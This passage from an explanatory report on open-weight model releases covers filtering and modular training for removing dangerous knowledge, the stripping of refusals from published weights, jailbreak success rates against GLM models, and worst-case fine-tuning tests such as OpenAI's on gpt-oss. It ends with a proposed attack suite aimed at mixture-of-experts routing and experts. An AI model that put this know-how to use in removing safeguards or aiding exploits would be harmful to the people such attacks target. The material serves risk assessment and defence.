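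In another experiment, a fifth of the Spanish text used to train a bilingual model of 64 million parameters was unlabeled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as they would have from 965,000 tokens (0.7% as many) in ordinary training. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was tiny by current standards.

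*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports less encouraging results. The researchers masked gradients to confine repeated passages to certain neurons. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one, and deleting those neurons made it worse still. The researchers concluded that a model needs some neurons that learn from all its text.

### One training run, several models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, present GRAM, a method that places a small module for each topic beside a large shared network in every layer. GRAM runs the virology module and the shared network together on virology text, but the shared network learns from only some of that text, while the module learns from all of it. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood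 in for specialized code. The developer can keep any combination of the four modules, so one training run yields 16 models. Training a separate model on filtered data for each of just five combinations would take five times the computation.

GRAM did about as well as filtering when all the training text was labeled, and better when half of it was unlabeled. Roland and colleagues scored a model's knowledge of a topic by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same performance, so a lower score means less knowledge. With half the labels missing, the removed topics scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering.

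A score of 0.60 means the stripped model still knew a good deal about the removed topic, predicting text on it as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models gain most of their skill on any topic from general language, which no module can isolate. This fits their finding that, with complete labels, the gap between stripped and ordinary models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, Roland and colleagues tested relearning only mildly, with about half a million tokens per topic, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

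In GRAM, labels decide which modules run during training and no router chooses among them for each token, so it is not an MoE design. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dual-use modules before publishing the weights. Switching them off would not help, because anyone with the file could switch them back on. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives post-training, which every chat model goes through. Cloud worked on this study and both earlier ones on routing, so the three are not independent evidence.

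Filtering is simpler and about as effective for a developer who has good labels and wants only a public model. Modules make more sense for a developer who also wants to offer the full model to trusted users or who can't label the data reliably.

### Experts trained on separate data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an MoE model. It is designed to let organizations contribute to a model without handing over their data. The researchers first trained a dense 7-billion-parameter model on public text. Each data owner then copies this model, adds a new expert beside the original feed-forward network in every layer, and trains only the new expert and its row of the router's matrix. Because all the experts learn to work with the same public model, they can run together without joint training. The finished model had one public expert and seven others, with 37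 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active per token.

Leaving out a contributor means deleting the weights of the expert trained on their data and that expert's row in the router. No other weights were trained on that data, so the deletion is guaranteed to remove its influence. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

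The guarantee covers data, but a model may have an ability without being trained on the data that seems to teach it. Shi and colleagues' results for the public model, which was trained on none of the seven private collections, show how much this varies.

| Test | Public model alone | FlexOlmo, all eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
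| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |

The public model wrote news nearly as well as the full one, even though the public data excluded news articles. It could do very little maths or programming without the extra experts, but other data can fill part of that gap. An expert trained on educational texts scored 13.6 in maths without any of the maths collection. A developer who left out a "virology expert" would therefore know exactly which documents had no influence on the model, but would still have to test what the model could do.

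### Facts a model can work out

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) show the same gap at the level of single facts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article used the model's shared neurons plus its own small selection of neurons from a common pool. When they deactivated an article's selected neurons, the model lost most facts that appeared only in that article but kept facts that appeared in several articles.

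Some facts unique to the article also survived. A model retrained from scratch without the article could predict them too, presumably by inferring them from related material. Removing a document perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can't work out what it contained. Tests can't prove that an ability is absent either, because a stronger attack might reveal one that weaker attacks missed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests.

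Filtering also does little about harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text have sometimes been less robust to attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to write abuse. If they are right, developers would still have to rely on refusals to prevent harassment or propaganda, and those refusals would be as easy to strip as before.

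### Extending the methods to larger MoE models

Two 2026 studies build on these MoE designs, though neither tries to remove dangerous knowledge. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends FlexOlmo's approach to post-training, with five experts. Freezing the shared layers had worked in pretraining but failed in post-training, so the researchers let each expert's training change those layers and then averaged the results. This weakens FlexOlmo's guarantee, because deleting an expert now leaves behind shared weights that its data influenced.

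In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an MoE model with 14 billion parameters (1 billion active) to organize its experts by subject without labels. They note that experts in ordinary MoE models tend to specialize in features such as punctuation or prepositions. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Since a document usually stays on one subject, groups of experts come to specialize in subjects such as maths or code.

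Keeping only the most relevant quarter of EMO's experts for a subject lowered scores on tests of that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in an ordinary MoE model. The chosen experts are therefore enough for their subject, but the other experts could still contain knowledge of it. A developer would need to rule that out before deleting the biology experts and publishing the rest. EMO also has a shared expert, which could hold some of the same knowledge.

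Both models are far smaller than today's leading open-weight models. Developers would also have to choose these designs before pretraining, because an existing MoE model has no biology module to delete.

### Entangled science and open books

Dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon. Removing only weapons-related text may leave enough for a model to infer the rest, while removing everything relevant would make the model useless to biologists. Routing might allow more precise removal, but it can't separate two abilities that rely on the same facts. Cybersecurity may be harder still, since attacking software and repairing it both start with finding a flaw.

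Imperfect labels make the problem worse. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer may not learn that a filter is bad until after an expensive training run. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They add that published descriptions of models often omit how much data developers removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another fails.

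The most serious objection is that a model can look up the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a paper abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so filtering offered little protection once the information was supplied. Adding circuit breakers stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same test.

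O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, so can a person, and the model adds little. Their argument is weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. But the test questions were easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test measured reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could guide someone through a long laboratory project, where much of the difficulty lies in details that papers leave out. Filtering should therefore protect best on subjects where the dangerous details are hard to find in print, and those are also the subjects on which an attacker would have the most trouble collecting text for fine-tuning.

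## Deciding whether to release weights

Someone will probably strip the refusals from any popular open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what the model could do without refusals and what people with harmful aims can already get elsewhere.

### What the altered model adds

Suppose a novice can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a search engine and the models already available for download. With a new model, stripped of its refusals, the same person completes 22%. Publishing the new model adds two points. If the figure were 50%, it would add thirty. Writers on AI policy call this difference marginal risk, and it can be written as

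$$\Delta=\max_{a\in A}C_a-C_0$$

where $C_a$ is what a person can achieve with the model after attack $a$, $A$ is the set of attacks that someone might use (including no attack at all), and $C_0$ is what the same person can achieve without the model. An attack that removes every refusal but ruins the model has a low $C_a$ and drops out of the maximum.

Choosing $C_0$ is the hard part. The strongest hacking models of mid-2026 were closed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. On those figures, GLM-5.2 did not improve on the best hacking tools in existence. But few attackers could use those tools freely, because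 Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the public versions of the closed models have outer filters that were absent when CAISI tested them.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that monitoring had deterred attackers because using a closed model risked revealing their plans to the company running it. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. Saxe doesn't measure how many attackers the monitoring deterred, but the argument is a good reason for $C_0$ to include only tools that a person can use unobserved.

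That leaves other open-weight models as the main comparison, which is also flawed because small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each add three points, each looks minor, but together they add thirty. Open-weight models have been advancing in similar but larger steps. CAISI later gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an ExploitBench score of 32%, one and a half times GLM-5.2's. A developer can avoid this drift by refusing to release models above a fixed level of danger, whatever its rivals have done. However, a fixed limit may block a release that would not have increased the danger.

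### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could. They trained away the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text.

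Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with a fixed threshold, the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" capability, and with other open-weight models. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level in both subjects. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available in open-weight models but would not advance it substantially. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model came close to the altered model without any special training. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

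OpenAI had better training software and more expertise than nearly any attacker, so the test probably overstated what most people could have done with the model in 2025. But it may understate what people can do later, because the weights will circulate for years and someone could combine them with better search tools, agent software or training data than Wallace and colleagues had.

The mixture-of-experts design hardly mattered to the test, because Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals with ordinary training and did not need to locate safety-critical experts. A developer who tests a version without refusals already assumes that an attacker will find some way to remove them. A cleverer method would change the result only if it left the model more capable, which is possible. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, harmful fine-tuning lowered gpt-oss-20b's general knowledge score by about eight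 points, and a method that avoided this loss would give an attacker a better model. OpenAI dealt with this problem by training its model for ability as well as compliance.

### How later models were assessed

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only gpt-oss's developer reported testing deliberately altered weights, and none reported a staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't judge unreported tests.

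CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results on cyber ability or safeguards for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran its own tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with or without jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten requests to develop a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) that stated no malicious purpose. CAISI didn't test a copy with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Testing such a copy may not matter much for exploits, since the model already complied with those requests. A stripped copy could be noticeably more helpful with biology, where GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive questions.

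Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Outside assessments followed in September and October.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a personal blog post about their analysis, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex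 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in independent tests, the security firm Irregular saw the model complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. CAISI published its assessment of the model on September 17, Anthropic published its own on September 29, and AsiaOne reported Irregular's a month later. These tests could help defenders prepare, but they came too late to influence the release. Some developers assess misuse before release. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* quotes a Microsoft representative as saying the company evaluates the risks of people running its open models on their own internet-connected machines. The statement doesn't mention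 testing altered weights.

### Altered copies in circulation

People openly share models whose refusals have been edited out, commonly labeled "abliterated". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with that label, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, but that count includes two other labels.

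These numbers measure uploads, which are a poor guide to misuse. Uploaders choose the labels, one model can appear in many versions, and some versions may barely work. There is less evidence of actual use. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a January 2026 Reuters report by Vicens, says researchers found thousands of internet-connected servers running open models, with the guardrails removed in hundreds of cases. This shows that people run altered models, but not what they use them for.

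GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a new model can join them. By early October, about five weeks after the planned release, Hugging Face had taken down an altered copy advertised for offensive cyber operations. Another altered copy from the same uploader was still there in November, though users had to accept a page of conditions to get it. The uploader claims that this second copy refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200, a second-hand figure that is in line with the estimates for other large models.

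Stokel-Walker describes disagreement about whether a platform should host such copies. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. The developer of one removal tool said it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could do the work themselves but thought mass distribution was different. Andrew Arditi, who led the research on the refusal direction, said he felt torn.

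Takedowns probably most hinder people with little skill, who depend on copies with the safeguards already removed. They do little against anyone who has already downloaded such a copy, and a developer considering a release can't rely on them.

### What openness is worth

In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, said the main benefits of open weights are that more people can take part in AI research, a few large companies have less control of the market, and users can process data without sending it to anyone else. For example, a hospital could run a model on patient records inside its own building. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights at that time.

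Research on MoE safeguards has itself benefited from open weights. Outsiders could disable experts, change routing and test defences only because they had the weights. CAISI could also run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's cooperation. If leading developers had kept all their models closed, outsiders would know far less about how refusals fail and would have to rely on the companies' claims about how well safeguards work.

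The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that neither figure measures open-weight AI. Open-source software also differs from a model whose developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data, because anyone can inspect the software's source code and rebuild the software from it.

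Open models can also help defenders, who may need one that doesn't refuse to look for flaws. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize Z.ai's safeguards, accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. Restricted access can provide some of this benefit. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, whose weights were not published. But Anthropic chose those partners, and a small company, or a government that doesn't want to depend on an American supplier, may have no such access.

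### What restriction could prevent

The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can't undo a release, and licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military uses but whose models the Chinese military allegedly used anyway.

Large models still need expensive hardware, but governments are not the only ones who can afford it. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 can run on eight Nvidia H200 processors. At $3 per processor-hour, renting them would cost $24 an hour.

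Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Evidence of harm from language models is less direct. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because abilities were growing quickly and a dangerous model might already be public by the time anyone noticed.

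Restricting the release of weights can also give defenders more time. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If defenders get a powerful closed model first, they have roughly the length of this lag to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model. Whether this is enough depends on how fast people install the repairs. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a hospital's old equipment may stay vulnerable for years.

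Withholding a model's weights may achieve little if another developer publishes an equally capable model a month later. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This weakens the case for withholding a model that only matches existing open ones. But it is a poor reason to publish a model well ahead of existing open ones, because defenders would lose months of preparation.

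### What the rules require

The EU has the most detailed rules. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Article 55 also requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks.

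The Act treats architecture mainly as something to document. It doesn't distinguish dense models from MoE models, and Article 55 doesn't say that adversarial testing must include altered weights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further by calling for developers of models with systemic risk to build safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor open weights afterward.

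Architecture affects which models the stricter rules cover. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a dense model with 1.1 trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 1.5 trillion tokens. An MoE model of the same total size with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, would cross it only after about 30 trillion. Some of this difference is reasonable because the threshold is meant to roughly track ability, but the difference has nothing to do with how easily someone could strip a model's refusals.

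People who modify models mostly fall outside these duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and stripping refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Testing in the United States is largely voluntary. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on advanced AI. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found that the country had voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology but no enforceable rules specific to open weights. Congress was considering bills on frontier AI in December 2026, but none had become law.

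### Five ways to release a model

Developers can choose a degree of openness between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues propose tying that degree to demonstrated safety, with weights published only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. Because refusals are so easy to remove, the evidence would have to show that the model without them adds little danger or lacks the relevant knowledge.

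| Option | What outsiders get | What still protects after tampering | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | all the weights | nothing reliable, if the model has the knowledge | no recall |
| Staged access | limited use first, weights later | nothing extra once the weights are out | delay |
| Filtered training data | all the weights of a model that lacks some knowledge | the missing knowledge, until someone restores it | weak where harmful and useful knowledge overlap |
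| Withheld component | part of the model, with the rest on a server | the missing part, unless someone rebuilds it | slow, and dependent on the developer |
| No release | use through the developer's service | filters, logs and bans | least research access, privacy and competition |

Full release is easiest to defend when a model does no better at harmful tasks than models people already have, even after someone removes its refusals and trains it for those tasks. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss, and the argument doesn't depend on refusals being hard to remove.

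Staged access helps only if the developer acts on what it learns. Two weeks of testing could reveal an unexpected ability in a model like GLM-5.3, and the developer could then cancel the release or warn the makers of vulnerable software. If the developer only uses the time to train better refusals, the delay will do little against people who alter the weights. A longer testing period gives defenders more time but keeps researchers and smaller companies waiting.

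Filtering training data works better for subjects such as biology than for hacking. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch to use filtering.

An MoE model's experts are already separate blocks, so a developer could publish most of them and keep the rest on its own server, but this could make the model slow. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has experts in all 48 of its layers. If some were withheld from every layer, each token could require up to 48 exchanges with the server. At 20 milliseconds each, 48 exchanges would add almost a second per token, or about eight minutes for a 500-token answer. Keeping one continuous group of layers on the server instead would require a single exchange per token, adding about ten seconds to the same answer.

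Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld portions of a model, and that little is known about how much harder this becomes with larger portions or models. The withheld portion also has to contain knowledge that the remaining experts lack, which an ordinary MoE model doesn't guarantee. Encryption isn't a practical alternative yet, because existing methods for running a model without decrypting it can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

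Keeping the weights closed is the best protection against tampering, provided nobody steals them, but it concentrates control of the technology in the companies that own the models. Casper and colleagues think a good outcome will involve a balance of open and closed models. Publishing some models might enable serious misuse, while withholding others might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power.

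### A test that includes the experts

Architecture should affect a release decision if it changes what an altered model can do, or if the developer is relying on a safeguard that someone could bypass through the experts. A developer could find out by extending the usual tests in four steps:

1. Remove refusals with the best general methods, such as fine-tuning and direction edits, and measure how much ability remains.
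2. Repeat this with methods aimed at the MoE design: disabling neurons in routed and shared experts, changing the routing, and retraining selected experts. Combine some of these with jailbreak prompts, as Fayyaz and colleagues did.
3. Compare each targeted attack with the same change to other experts that run equally often, to separate lost safeguards from general damage.
4. Take the most capable altered versions, train them further on the dangerous subject, and compare them with the best existing open models.

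The fourth step matters most for the decision. Suppose existing open models solve 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the new model solves 43% after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. If an attack on the experts removes the refusals with less damage, so that the model solves 50%, releasing the weights adds ten points of dangerous capability instead of three. An attack that leaves the model solving 41% doesn't change the decision, however few experts it involves, and one that reaches the same 43% for a few dollars less hardly affects it.

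The extra computation would be cheap. Under the same assumptions as the earlier cost comparison, and with 250,000 training tokens per run, one run on a model with 55 billion active parameters would take about 14 minutes of processor time and cost about 70 cents. Running TamperBench's nine attacks with 40 settings each would cost about $250. Four more attacks aimed at the experts would add 160 runs and about $110. These are ideal figures, and a trillion-parameter model needs many processors at once and uses them less efficiently, but even at ten times the price the additional runs would cost about $1,100.

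Testing what the altered models can do would cost more. If five versions each made 410 attempts at building an exploit, using a million tokens per attempt, the computation would cost about $1,900 at ideal rates, or $19,000 with a tenfold allowance for inefficiency. Staff would probably be the largest expense, because targeted attacks need people who understand the model's internals, and the fourth step may need experts in biology or hacking. By comparison, the computation for training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would cost around $80 million at the same ideal rates.

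Money is therefore a weak reason to skip the test, but there are stronger ones. Casper and colleagues note that trying every attack and setting would take too much compute, so a good result can't rule out a better attack. The test also produces dangerous models and detailed knowledge of how to make them. A developer would need to secure both, and could publish the scores without the methods. Outside testers would need the weights before release, which adds a risk of theft.

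The targeted attacks would probably change little for a developer who already assumes that refusals will fail and tests a capable version of the model without them. They are essential for a developer who relies on a tamper-resistant safeguard or a missing set of experts to justify publishing a more dangerous model. That release depends on the claim that nobody can get around the protection, and a test that ignores the experts would leave out one of the obvious ways to try.
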